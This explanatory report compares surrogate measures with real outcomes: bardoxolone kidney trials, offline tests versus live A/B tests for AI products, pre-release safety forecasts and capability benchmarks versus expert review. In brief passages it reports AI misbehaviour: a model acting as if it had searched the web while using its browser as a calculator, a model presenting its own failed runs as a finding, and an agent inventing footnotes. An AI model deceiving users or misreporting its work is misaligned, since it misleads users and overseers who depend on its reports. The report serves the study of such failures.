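The first large trial, BEACON, tested bardoxolone in people with diabetic kidney disease and an eGFR of 15 to 29. *Eat Your Broccoli*, a review of related drugs, reports that the investigators stopped the trial early because more patients on bardoxolone were hospitalized with heart failure or died of it. After a median of nine months, eGFR had risen by 5.5 on the drug and fallen by 0.9 on placebo. *NRF2 in kidney physiology and disease* adds that bardoxolone raised blood pressure and albuminuria and caused weight loss. Of the two main proxies in kidney medicine, eGFR therefore improved while albuminuria worsened. This may be because the drug made the surviving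 glomeruli filter harder without protecting them.

Reata, the US company that developed bardoxolone, then tried it in Alport syndrome, an inherited disease that often destroys the kidneys in early adulthood. *Effects of Bardoxolone Methyl in Alport Syndrome* (Warady, Pergola and colleagues, 2022) describes the trial, CARDINAL, which randomly assigned 77 patients to the drug and 80 to placebo. Patients stopped treatment for four weeks after the first year and again after the second, so that investigators could distinguish a temporary rise in filtration from lasting protection.

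| Week | Treatment | eGFR on bardoxolone minus eGFR on placebo (mL/min/1.73 m²) |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | On | 9.2 |
| 52 | Off for four weeks | 5.4 |
| 100 | On | 7.4 |
| 104 | Off for four weeks | 4.4 |

All four differences were statistically significant. A difference of 7.4 over 100 weeks is about 3.9 a year, several times the 0.44 threshold for total slope, although that threshold applies to longer and much larger trials. Three patients in each group developed kidney failure, too few to show whether the drug prevented it.

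FDA reviewers doubted that four weeks off bardoxolone was long enough for its effect to wear off. MedCity News (2022) reports their view that the off-treatment readings still reflected reversible effects, so the trial's design could not show whether the drug slowed the disease. According to BioWorld, the reviewers also noted that some of the final readings came only 14 days after the last dose, and that the difference was smaller when they required a 28-day gap.

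The FDA's outside advisers also objected that the difference between the groups in CARDINAL shrank in the second year, both on and off treatment. A drug that slows the yearly loss by 2 should produce a difference of 2 after one year and 4 after two. Patients stopping the drug may explain some of the shrinkage, because the on-treatment comparison included them and only 66% of the bardoxolone group completed treatment, compared with 84% of the placebo group.

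A later analysis used every reading from around week 104, including those from patients who had stopped the drug much earlier, and found a difference of only 1.5 (confidence interval −1.9 to 4.9). Including those patients would understate a benefit that depends on continued treatment, but the result does suggest that little of the gain lasts once patients stop.

The 13 advisers voted unanimously against approval in December 2021, Healio (2022) reports, and the FDA rejected the application the following February. Global Genes' *FDA Rejects Reata's Bardoxolone as Treatment for Chronic Kidney Disease* reports that the agency concluded the data did not show that the drug slowed the loss of kidney function. The FDA told the company that one way to show this would be a well-controlled study that found a clinically relevant effect on the rate of loss.

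In AYAME, the apparent benefit shrank as the endpoint depended less on the eGFR proxy and more on end-stage disease itself. The hazard ratio of 0.56 was for end-stage disease or a 30% fall in eGFR. Medicom gives 0.69 for end-stage disease or a 40% fall, and there was no difference for end-stage disease alone.

A temporary boost to filtration could produce this pattern. Suppose a patient starts with a GFR of 30 and loses 3 a year, and a drug raises whatever filtration remains by 20% without slowing the loss. The time to each endpoint would be:

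| | 30% fall (GFR 21) | 40% fall (GFR 18) | GFR of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the drug | 3.0 years | 4.0 years | 8.0 years |
| With the drug | 4.2 years | 5.0 years | 8.3 years |

The drug delays the 30% fall by 14 months but delays a GFR of 6, one of AYAME's criteria for end-stage disease, by only four months. Nobody has shown that bardoxolone works this way. AYAME, which excluded patients with risk factors for heart failure, also did not repeat BEACON's excess of heart problems. But Japan's drug regulator had told Kyowa Kirin that an application would also have to address the time to end-stage disease. Global Genes' *Reata Ends Development of Bardoxolone in Chronic Kidney Disease* reports that Reata followed Kyowa Kirin in dropping bardoxolone for kidney disease.

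### How regulators grade surrogates

In a September 2023 opinion, the European Medicines Agency accepted GFR slope as a validated surrogate endpoint for trials of chronic kidney disease progression (Taylor, Heerspink and colleagues, 2025, *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments*). Validated is the higher of the two main regulatory grades, above "reasonably likely". The FDA lists GFR and creatinine as endpoints that can support traditional approval, but the bardoxolone decision shows that the agency need not accept every rise in eGFR as a benefit.

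Albuminuria has the lower grade of acceptance, and only for some uses. Tufts Medicine reports that both agencies accept it as reasonably likely to predict benefit in IgA nephropathy, and that its use for full approval in focal segmental glomerulosclerosis is under review. Clinical Trials Arena reports that the FDA granted accelerated approval to Voyxact, a drug for IgA nephropathy, in November 2025, after it had reduced protein in the urine by 51% relative to placebo. The two-year eGFR results came later.

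Agencies that decide whether a health system should pay for a drug tend to be more cautious. There is no international agreement on how strong a surrogate must be, but Taylor and colleagues note that Germany's assessment institute treats a trial-level correlation of at least 0.85, or an R² of about 0.72, as high. Total slope meets that threshold even at the lower end of its credible interval. The central estimates for albuminuria and chronic slope are below it.

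Most surrogates come into use through negotiation between the FDA and individual companies. The agency publishes a table of more than 200 surrogates that have supported approvals or could do so. *Confirming Hope*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, points out that the table does not give the strength of evidence for any of them, but companies still use it as a guide to what the FDA will accept.

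A 2016 US law set up a more open route, the Biomarker Qualification Program. Once the FDA qualifies a biomarker for a stated use, any company can rely on it for that use without negotiating again. According to IFP, a US think tank, the only surrogate endpoint the programme has fully qualified for pivotal trials is bone mineral density in osteoporosis, which was qualified on 19 December 2025.

Doctors had measured bone density since the 1980s, but it lost credibility as a surrogate in the 1990s, when a trial found that fluoride made bones denser without preventing fractures. Fluoride changes the chemistry of bone and makes it more brittle, but other osteoporosis drugs do not. To make the case for those drugs, a small academic group pooled 50 trials with more than 150,000 participants. The project took 12 years on a budget of about $2 million, and the group spent much of that time obtaining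 data that companies and research groups already held.

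## Shipping a change to an AI system on test scores alone

The group that qualified bone density took 12 years to pool its 50 trials. Companies with AI products can collect similar evidence much faster because they often try a change on some users before releasing it to everyone. In these live tests, also called A/B tests, a company randomly assigns users to the old or the new version and compares the results. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Gong, Liggett and colleagues, 2026) reports that Microsoft ran live tests on 24 candidate versions while developing one code-suggestion system.

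Live tests take time and expose users to bad versions, so teams would like to release ("ship") some changes on test scores alone. Schultzberg asks when this is safe. His example is an AI agent for customer support. An AI judge checks whether the agent's replies to a fixed set of requests are correct and follow company policy. The outcome the company cares about is whether real customers get their problem solved without being transferred to a person or contacting support again within seven days.

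### Four kinds of validity

Schultzberg distinguishes four claims that people may make when they call a test valid:

| Level | Question for the support agent | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Single outputs | Does the judge agree with people about which replies are correct? | Human labels on the same replies |
| Models | Does the test rank different models as people would? | Benchmark scores and human preferences |
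| Individual users | Within one live test, does the change affect a customer's outcome only through the test score? | Score and outcome for the same customer |
| Changes | When past changes raised the score, did more customers get their problem solved? | Effects of many past changes on both |

Shipping a change on test scores alone requires evidence that when a change raises scores, it also improves results for customers. If a new prompt makes replies more thorough, the judge and human graders may agree that the replies are better, while customers find them too long and ask to speak to a person. Evidence that the test ranks models correctly isn't enough either, because models can differ far more from one another than two versions of a prompt do.

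Teams usually cannot check the claim about individual users, because the test grades replies to stored requests, while the live test tracks customers. Even if they could check it and found that scores predict outcomes for individual users, that would not guarantee that a change's effect on scores predicts its effect on outcomes. The same is true of drugs.

### Removing noise from past results

The team first logs past changes, recording how each one affected the test score and the share of problems solved in a live test. Sampling error in both figures makes the relationship between them look weaker than it is.

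In the running example, the true R² across changes is 0.6. The effects are in percentage points, and the team knows the size of the sampling errors from the number of test items and customers. It can therefore subtract the error variances:

| | Observed | Sampling error | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of effects on the score | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Variance of effects on problems solved | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
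| Covariance of the two effects | 0.465 | 0 | 0.465 |
| R² (covariance squared, divided by both variances) | 0.24 | – | 0.60 |

Real differences between changes account for 80% of the observed variance in scores and 50% of the observed variance in outcomes, so a true R² of 0.6 appears as 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24. A team that saw only the 0.24 might abandon a useful test.

The covariance needs no correction if the two sampling errors are independent, which is plausible when the test and the live experiment use separate data. The errors may be correlated if the team scores the same conversations in which it measures the outcome. In Schultzberg's simulations, an error correlation of 0.5 raised the estimated R² from about 0.6 to 0.98.

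A log that contains only changes that passed an earlier offline check can also be misleading. Its narrower range of scores would normally make the relationship look weaker, but the subtraction can then remove more variance than the data contain. In one example, a true R² of 0.6 came out as 1.

### The ship, test or kill rule

The corrected figures allow the team to predict the effect of a new change. In the example, past changes raised the score by 0.5 points on average and the share of problems solved by 0.05. If the true effects and the errors follow bell curves, a new change that raises the score by x points has this expected effect on problems solved:

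expected effect = 0.05 + 0.093 × (x − 0.5)

The slope is the covariance (0.465) divided by the variance including sampling error (5), because the new score also contains sampling error. The actual effect varies around this prediction with a standard deviation of 0.216.

If a change raises the score by 2 points, the expected benefit is 0.19 points, with a 19% chance of no benefit or harm. To reduce that risk to 10%, the expected benefit must be 1.28 standard deviations above zero, or 0.277 points, which takes a score gain of 2.94 points. This gain is called the surrogate threshold effect. By the same reasoning, a change that lowers the score by 3.02 points or more has at most a 10% chance of being beneficial. The team ships changes that raise the score by at least 2.94 points, drops those that lower it by at least 3.02, and runs live tests on the rest.

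Even with an R² of 0.6, the rule avoids a live test for only 20% of changes, shipping 14% and rejecting 6%. A more precise test would help, because halving the standard error of the score from 1 point to 0.5 would lower the shipping threshold to 2.36. Doubling it to 2 points would raise the threshold to 5.18.

The 10% risk applies to a change exactly at the threshold. Most shipped changes score higher, so only about 5% of them fail to help. Schultzberg warns that teams can lose this margin if they keep revising a change until it just passes.

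A real team would also have to estimate the figures given in the example. Schultzberg simulated this with a target of at most 5% of shipped changes failing to help. The share exceeded 5% in 20% of logs with 100 past changes and in 13% of logs with 200.

### A judge that treats two versions differently

Subtracting sampling error does not correct for a judge's bias against one version. Suppose the support agent's old version answers 63% of requests correctly and its new version 65%. The judge passes 90% of correct replies and 5% of incorrect ones. The table also shows what happens if the judge passes only 87% of the new version's correct replies, perhaps because it has seen fewer replies in their style.

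| Share of all replies | Old version | New version, same judge accuracy | New version, judge less sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and passed | 56.70% | 58.50% | 56.55% |
| Incorrect but passed | 1.85% | 1.75% | 1.75% |
| Test score | 58.55% | 60.25% | 58.30% |
| Apparent effect of the change | – | +1.70 | −0.25 |

When the judge is equally accurate for both versions, it shrinks every effect by 15%, which does little harm because the team fits its rule to scores with the same shrinkage. But if the judge's sensitivity is three points lower for the new version, a true improvement of 2 points looks like a decline of 0.25 points. Adding test items would make the team more certain of the wrong answer, because the judge would make the same kind of error on the new items.

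If the team knows only that the judge's accuracy might differ by up to three points between versions, a score change of −0.25 is compatible with a true effect from −3.8 to +3.2. To narrow this range, people have to label replies from both versions. The residual audit proposed by Landesberg and Narayan uses such labels, but the usual 50 to 200 would be too few here. Graders would need to label about 2,800 replies from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the judge's sensitivity from 90% to 87%.

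### Headlines and clicks

Schultzberg tried the method on public data from Upworthy, a US media site that tested different headlines for the same article on its readers. After he excluded tests with faulty randomisation or too few views, 183 headline changes remained. GPT-4o-mini rated each headline five times, from 0 to 100, on how clearly it told readers what they would get. The outcome was the share of readers who clicked.

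Even after correction for noise, R² was only 0.023. Real differences made up an estimated 93% of the variance in scores and 74% of the variance in clicks, so noise was not the main problem. At 10% risk, the shipping threshold was 134 points. No change on a 100-point scale can reach that, so every change went to a live test.

The weak relationship is unsurprising, because the judge scored how informative each headline was, and a headline that withholds the point may attract more clicks. The data are also about headlines rather than changes to an AI product. They show that the rule can reject an unsuitable test, but they are poor evidence about tests designed to predict the outcome.

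Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, used the same archive to study language models as substitutes for human participants. The raw model responses recovered only 39% of the effect on people, and calibration against human results closed the gap. But they conclude that without human outcomes, nobody can verify that the calibration holds for a new kind of change.

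### Results from AI products

Companies have begun to publish comparisons of offline test results and customer satisfaction for real AI products. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) reports a strong correlation between the two across about ten versions of a support agent at the bank Nubank. The two best versions cut the failure rate on offline tests by 20 to 25 points and raised a customer satisfaction score by 37 points. Another version barely improved on the tests and raised satisfaction very little.

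However, the comparison used total improvement since the original version, which could only search a knowledge base or transfer the customer to a person. Later versions gradually added tools and instructions. If both measures rose over time, they would correlate even if their gains at individual steps did not match. So the result is better evidence that the measures agree on large improvements than that they agree on a small change to the latest version.

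Gong and colleagues at Microsoft compared offline scores with the results of 20 live tests across two phases of development. None of the correlations they present was statistically significant after adjusting for the number of comparisons, and some changed direction between phases. The main score on one benchmark correlated more strongly with suggestions that programmers dismissed (0.84 and 0.60 in the two phases) than with those they accepted (0.25 and 0.05), possibly because models with higher scores made more suggestions.

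These results do not prove that the benchmarks are useless, because each correlation used at most ten live tests, with no correction for noise. The analysis also omitted four live tests that Microsoft had stopped early, mostly because of clear harm. Data on such failures are especially important for setting a shipping rule.

The live test can itself mislead. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an invented example in which users ask two models to draft emails. Both succeed on 90% of routine requests, but the better model succeeds on 70% of difficult ones and the other on only 30%. The better model's first drafts are so good that most of its users try something difficult next, while the weaker model's users mostly stay with routine tasks. As a result, the better model succeeds on 72% of second requests and the weaker one on 83%. A live test that compared overall success rates would favour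 the weaker model, while an offline test that gave both models the same requests would favour the better one.

Nubank also uses offline scores in a less risky way, to choose which changes deserve a live test. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank screened 29 configurations of a support agent in over 16,000 conversations with simulated customers. In the live test that followed, the share of cases that customers completed without asking for a person was 8.82 points higher with the chosen model. The evidence that simulated scores match real ones comes from only four versions. But because the bank still runs a live test before release, a misleading score is more likely to waste a test or rule out a good change than to put a bad version into general use.

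### Mixing unlike changes

A log of 200 changes is easier to assemble if it includes every kind, from small prompt edits to a switch of model. But mixing kinds can create a correlation between score and outcome that doesn't exist within any one kind. Suppose half the changes lower both the score and the outcome by 3 points on average, and the other half raise both by 3. Within each half, the two effects are uncorrelated, and each has a standard deviation of 1 point. The R² is then zero in each half but 0.81 in the combined log, because the score predicts the outcome only by showing which half a change belongs to.

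Schultzberg also simulated prompt edits with an R² of 0.72 and model switches with an R² of 0.02. Pooling the two gave an R² of 0.27. He applied a rule fitted to the pooled changes to model switches, with a target of at most 5% of shipped changes being unhelpful, but 10.6% of the switches it shipped did not help. A rule fitted to model switches alone had a threshold of 13.5 points and sent every switch to a live test.

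Teams should therefore define the groups before looking at the results. This leaves less data for each rule, and a group may still contain unnoticed differences. In another simulation, a fifth of the changes followed a weaker relationship that the team could not see. The estimated R² was nearly correct for the log as a whole, but 26% of shipped changes failed to help, against a target of 10%.

### Why a rule in use needs random audits

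Once a team adopts the rule, it stops collecting outcomes for the changes it ships or rejects on scores alone. In the running example, it runs live tests only for score changes between −3.02 and +2.94. If developers learn to produce large score gains that do not help customers, the remaining live tests may give much the same results as before.

Schultzberg recommends live-testing a random sample of the changes the rule would ship and, if necessary, of those it would reject. To audit a change, the team can release it to most users immediately and keep a small group on the old version. In the example, audited changes should raise the share of problems solved by 0.38 points on average, so a persistent shortfall would be a warning.

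He simulated a failure in which improvements beyond 2 points on the test began to reduce the real benefit. Without audits, about 19 of 150 changes shipped under the rule in each period, and about six of them did not help. Monitoring the ordinary live tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of runs. Auditing 40% of the changes due for release detected it in 96%, typically after three or four periods. A team that ships only a few changes a year would wait much longer for enough audits.

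### What would count as a trial for safety

For a safety measure, the change might be a new safeguard, training method or model. The team would need to know how the change affects both a safety score and how often harm occurs in real use, ideally by randomly assigning users to the old or new version.

OpenAI has published some evidence of this kind. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model and had a new model write the next reply. An AI grader checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use, and the rates it found served as forecasts. After the new model's release, the researchers compared the forecasts with the rates in real conversations.

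When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For the types of misbehaviour that OpenAI's usual tests also covered, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the usual tests. The usual tests consist of prompts that had previously led models to misbehave, so those prompts may be too unusual to predict ordinary behaviour.

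Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but this mostly reflects differences between kinds of misbehaviour, so a forecast can score well because common problems tend to stay common. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. Its largest error was for cases where the model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

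The correlation covers 60 pairs of forecast and result, but they come from only three releases, so they are far from 60 independent trials. Williams and colleagues also compared successive models without randomising users, and the typical rate varied more while one model was in use than from one model to the next. The same graders produced the forecasts and the results, so misbehaviour they could not recognise would be missing from both. OpenAI could improve the comparison by first releasing a model to a random share of users and having people check some of the grades.

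Trials would still accumulate slowly. A developer with one major release a month would need more than 16 years to reach the 200 changes in Schultzberg's example. Smaller changes to prompts and filters would provide data sooner, but their results might not apply to a new model.

Even this approach is of little use for rare and severe harms. If a model fails catastrophically once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million conversations has about a 10% chance of including at least one failure. A developer also could not responsibly give randomly chosen users a version it suspected of being dangerous to check whether its safety score was right.

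## Capability benchmarks compared with expert judgement of real work

A company with millions of users can run live tests, but most people choosing an AI model have to rely on published benchmark scores. Some researchers have checked these scores against a more expensive reference measure, the judgement of people who do the relevant work. Their studies show how well a score estimates what a model can do now and, in a few cases, whether a rising score reflects real improvement.

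### Code patches that maintainers would accept

On SWE-bench Verified, a model's patch (its proposed change to the code) only has to pass automated tests. In a real open-source project, a maintainer also has to approve the patch, and may refuse one that works but is badly written. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examines how often maintainers would refuse patches that pass the benchmark's tests.

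METR recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. They reviewed 296 patches from five AI models and 47 from human programmers, without being told which was which. The projects had merged all 47 human patches into their official code, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets a scaled score of 50%. METR counted patches that failed the automated tests as rejected.

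The table shows how far acceptance by maintainers fell short of the automated score, with standard errors in brackets.

| Comparison | Shortfall in level (points) | Shortfall in yearly gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All five models, unscaled | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| All five models, scaled | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| Only models that led the field at release, scaled | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
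| scikit-learn project, scaled | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx project, scaled | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest project, scaled | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

These figures imply that the models averaged about 58% on the tests and 23% with the maintainers, or 33% after scaling.

The scaling relies on a simple model of the maintainers' decisions:

acceptance rate = 0.68 × share of patches that are good enough

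This scaling assumes that all the human patches were good enough, that maintainers wrongly reject good AI patches as often as good human ones, and that they never accept a bad patch. If they accept some bad patches, the scaling slightly overstates how many of the models' patches are good. Suppose 70 of a model's 100 patches pass the tests and maintainers accept 34 of those. If maintainers never accept bad patches, 50 must be good, but if they accept one in ten bad patches, only 47 are.

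The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which are already in their projects' code, and accepted them more readily. In that case 68% is too high and the scaled AI scores are too low. Or a project may have raised its standards since merging those patches. Some rejections would then be correct by today's standards, and the scaled score would compare AI patches with older human work instead of showing how many AI patches a maintainer would accept now.

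Random error hardly changes the average of a set of GFR measurements, because it makes some too high and others too low. But when maintainers review good patches, every misjudgement is a rejection, so random error lowers the acceptance rate. Without a human baseline, METR could not have told how much of the shortfall came from such errors.

The baseline is uncertain too, because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 81%, and METR did not carry this uncertainty into the results. The gap in level would be 16 points at the lower limit and 30 at the upper, instead of 24. The baseline would have to fall to 39% for the gap to disappear, so it seems safe to conclude that the automated scores were too high. METR also tried a looser standard, counting a patch as a success if a maintainer thought it more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. The scaled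 scores were still only about half the automated ones.

The evidence on the trend is much weaker. The difference of 9.6 points a year is not significant at the usual 5% level, shrinks when only the leading models are counted, and reverses in scikit-learn. The slower rise in the maintainers' acceptance rate also doesn't mean that passing patches were getting worse. Automated scores rose by about 28 points a year. If maintainers had always accepted the same proportion of passing patches, their scaled acceptance rate would have risen by about 16 points a year, and it rose by about 18.

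METR also estimated time horizons, here the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time:

| Model | Time horizon by automated tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

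The same model ranked first on the tests and in the maintainers' reviews, but GPT-5 ranked second on the tests and tied for last in the reviews, where maintainers rejected more of its patches for poor code quality. The two rankings were more alike for the four Claude models, with only one pair changing places. These estimates are rough because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths.

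METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems. The maintainers worked without the automatic checks they normally use. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so one cannot simply subtract 24 points from a current model's score.

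### Epoch's tests on its own work

Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into a single index, has also tested models on jobs its staff do. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October round in which six models attempted 11 tasks, including graphic design, data tools and research planning. Each model had its own workspace, roughly the information a new employee would get, and one attempt without help.

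In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), graders checked AI models' work against lists of what they would require from an employee. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. They may have met mainly the easier requirements, so this score doesn't measure how close they were to replacing an employee. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of the work if an employee had submitted it.

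In November, Epoch published results for newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index, met the employee standard. A model can therefore lead the index without doing work that Epoch would accept from its staff, and the index's scale doesn't show what score a model needs before an employer would accept its work.

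The index and the real tasks gave roughly the same ranking of the leaders in the October round. GPT-6 Astra scored 169 on the index and Fable 5.1 scored 166, and the two tied on the real tasks.

A near-tie on the overall index can hide different strengths. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1. On the software benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. Someone choosing a model for programming would have done better to look at the software score.

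A tie on 11 tasks is also imprecise. If the difference between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average difference over 11 tasks has a standard error of about 7.5 points. Two models that tie could easily differ by 10 points on a larger set of similar tasks. Epoch's staff judged the work by their own standards, and another employer might care about different things.

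Successive rounds may also be hard to compare. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers keep dropping tasks that models already do well, the average can stay flat while models take over more of the work.

### Different samples of paid work

Some benchmarks try to close the gap by using tasks that resemble paid work. In February 2026, Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compared three of them:

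| Benchmark | Tasks | Average time for a person | Grading | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Office work from 44 occupations | 7 hours | Experts compare AI and human work | 74% |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and law | 2 hours | An AI checks a list of facts | 30% |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects, mostly multimedia | 29 hours | Experts compare AI and human work | 4% |

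GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index are all described as testing "real work", yet the best scores on them ranged from 4% to 74%. GDPval gives the model only the information it needs, whereas APEX-Agents mixes that information in with irrelevant files. The Remote Labor Index consists of projects that clients had paid for, many of which require video or 3D design. A single percentage for how much work AI can do would therefore depend mainly on the choice of tasks.

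Scores can also be too low for reasons unrelated to the model. Brand and Burnham point out that one set-up for the Remote Labor Index used a Linux desktop that could not run Photoshop, so models had to use weaker programs, which would be an unfair test of a human designer too.

High scores on self-contained tasks did not carry over to one researcher's job. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes his attempts to delegate three tasks to AI after GPT-5.2 had matched experts on GDPval. Claude Code built a working copy of an economic model's website, but many of the copy's predictions were wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article that still had so many faults after about 40 comments that he preferred to start again. A browser agent copied an article into a publishing system and made up the footnotes. Three tasks and one judge are weak evidence about jobs in general, but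 they include the kind of untidy work that GDPval leaves out.

### Exam questions and hospital records

Medical benchmarks raise the same problem, and hospitals already have records of the real work. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) tested MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam, against records from a large academic medical centre. For each question, they found 10 notes in which doctors had listed the correct answer, a drug or a diagnosis, in the section on assessment and treatment. They compared each model's accuracy on the exam questions with its accuracy on the matched cases.

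The final column below is not in the paper but follows from the other figures if every question counts equally.

| Model | Exam questions | All hospital cases | Cases matched to questions it got right | Cases matched to questions it got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
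| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |

Every model scored lower on the hospital cases than on the exam, by 6 to 43 points, so no single correction would turn exam scores into hospital accuracy. Exam scores put only 9 of the 21 pairs of models in the same order as hospital accuracy. The correlation between the two scores is about −0.06, although Alaa and colleagues describe it as modest. With seven models, the true correlation could still be strongly positive or strongly negative. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the hospital notes, and without it the correlation is about 0.18.

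A model was more likely to get a hospital case right if it had answered the matching exam question correctly, even though the model with the higher exam score was not more likely to get hospital cases right. Average accuracy was 45% on cases matched to correct answers and 23% on cases matched to wrong answers. Alaa and colleagues conclude that a correct exam answer adds little, because accuracy on the cases matched to correct answers was only somewhat higher than accuracy on all cases. But the figure for all cases includes those matched to correct answers, which makes the difference smaller. Some of the gap between 45% and 23% may arise because certain conditions are easy to recognise in both settings.

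Alaa and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept, and all the models they tested are now old. Two patients with the same diagnosis may have little else in common, so the matched cases may not have been a fair counterpart to the exam questions. Accuracy probably fell partly because the exam offers a choice of answers and the hospital notes do not. The reference measure was what a doctor had written down, and doctors make mistakes.

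### Where benchmarks and experts agreed

The same studies also contain evidence in favour of benchmarks. METR had maintainers review 31 AI patches, covering 27 problems, that had failed the automated tests. The maintainers found an acceptable patch for only one problem. The sample was small and not random, but it suggests that failing the tests was good evidence against a patch, even though passing them was weaker evidence in its favour.

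The tests also showed progress that acceptance rates didn't. Maintainers accepted hardly any more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But many of the newer model's patches now passed the tests and fell short only on code quality, and poorly written code is easier to fix than code that doesn't work. A team with a programmer to tidy up the patches would have benefited.

Benchmarks seem more reliable when the differences between models are large. Mantell and Stewart report that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, struggled with Epoch's tasks even when the tasks were well defined. The best of these models also trailed the leading closed models by six to seven months on Epoch's index of cybersecurity benchmarks. Similarly, offline tests and customers agreed on the large gains of Nubank's support agent.

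Simple arithmetic can explain why a benchmark might separate weak models from strong ones and still fail to separate the best. Suppose its scores estimate the quality of real work with a random error of 5 points:

R² = (spread of true quality)² / ((spread of true quality)² + 5²)

Among models whose true quality has a standard deviation of 20 points, R² is 0.94. Among a few leading models with a standard deviation of 3, it is 0.26. The same benchmark can therefore predict real performance well in a study that includes weak and strong models, but barely predict it in a study of only the top models.

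Performance on paid projects has also risen along with benchmark scores. When the Remote Labor Index first appeared, the best agent completed 2.5% of its projects to a professional standard. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Some of the gain may come from the software around the models, which the testers had also improved. Brand and Burnham expect models to become more useful as scores on all three work benchmarks rise, mainly as assistants for separate tasks, but they did not measure usefulness.

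### Errors of level, ranking and trend

A benchmark can give wrong results about how good a model is, which model is better, or how fast models are improving. These errors affect different decisions and need different fixes.

| What is wrong | Example | Decision at risk | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Automated tests overstated how many patches maintainers would accept | Whether to use the output without review | Recalibrate against expert grades |
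| Ranking | Exam scores did not order models by hospital accuracy | Which model to buy | Add a different measure, or grade the leading candidates on the buyer's own tasks |
| Trend | Acceptance may have risen more slowly than test scores | Forecasts and plans | Repeat the expert grading on old and new models |
| Nothing found so far | Patches that failed the tests were nearly always unacceptable | Which patches to discard | Review a random sample occasionally |

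Knowing the average error is not enough to correct test scores. In METR's study, a forecaster could subtract 24 points from the test score or multiply it by 0.58, and either rule would give the right average for the five models. For a new model that scores 90%, subtracting gives 66% and multiplying gives 52%. To choose between the rules, evaluators need expert grades for models with a wide range of scores.

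Recalibrating scores cannot by itself correct a wrong ranking. If one model scores 80% and another 70%, any rule that gives higher estimates for higher scores will keep them in that order, even if experts prefer the second model's work. To correct the order, the evaluator needs information that the score leaves out. For GPT-5's patches, a separate measure of code quality might have been enough. A buyer with two or three candidates may find it simpler to have staff grade some typical work from each, as Epoch did.

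Of the three, a trend takes the most work to check, because it requires expert grades for several generations of models. METR notes that maintainers' standards could shift as AI writes and reviews more of the code. If they became stricter, a real improvement in the models could look like no improvement. Evaluators can guard against this by keeping old patches and mixing some of them, unlabelled, into each new round of review.

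## Biological risk benchmarks compared with trials on people

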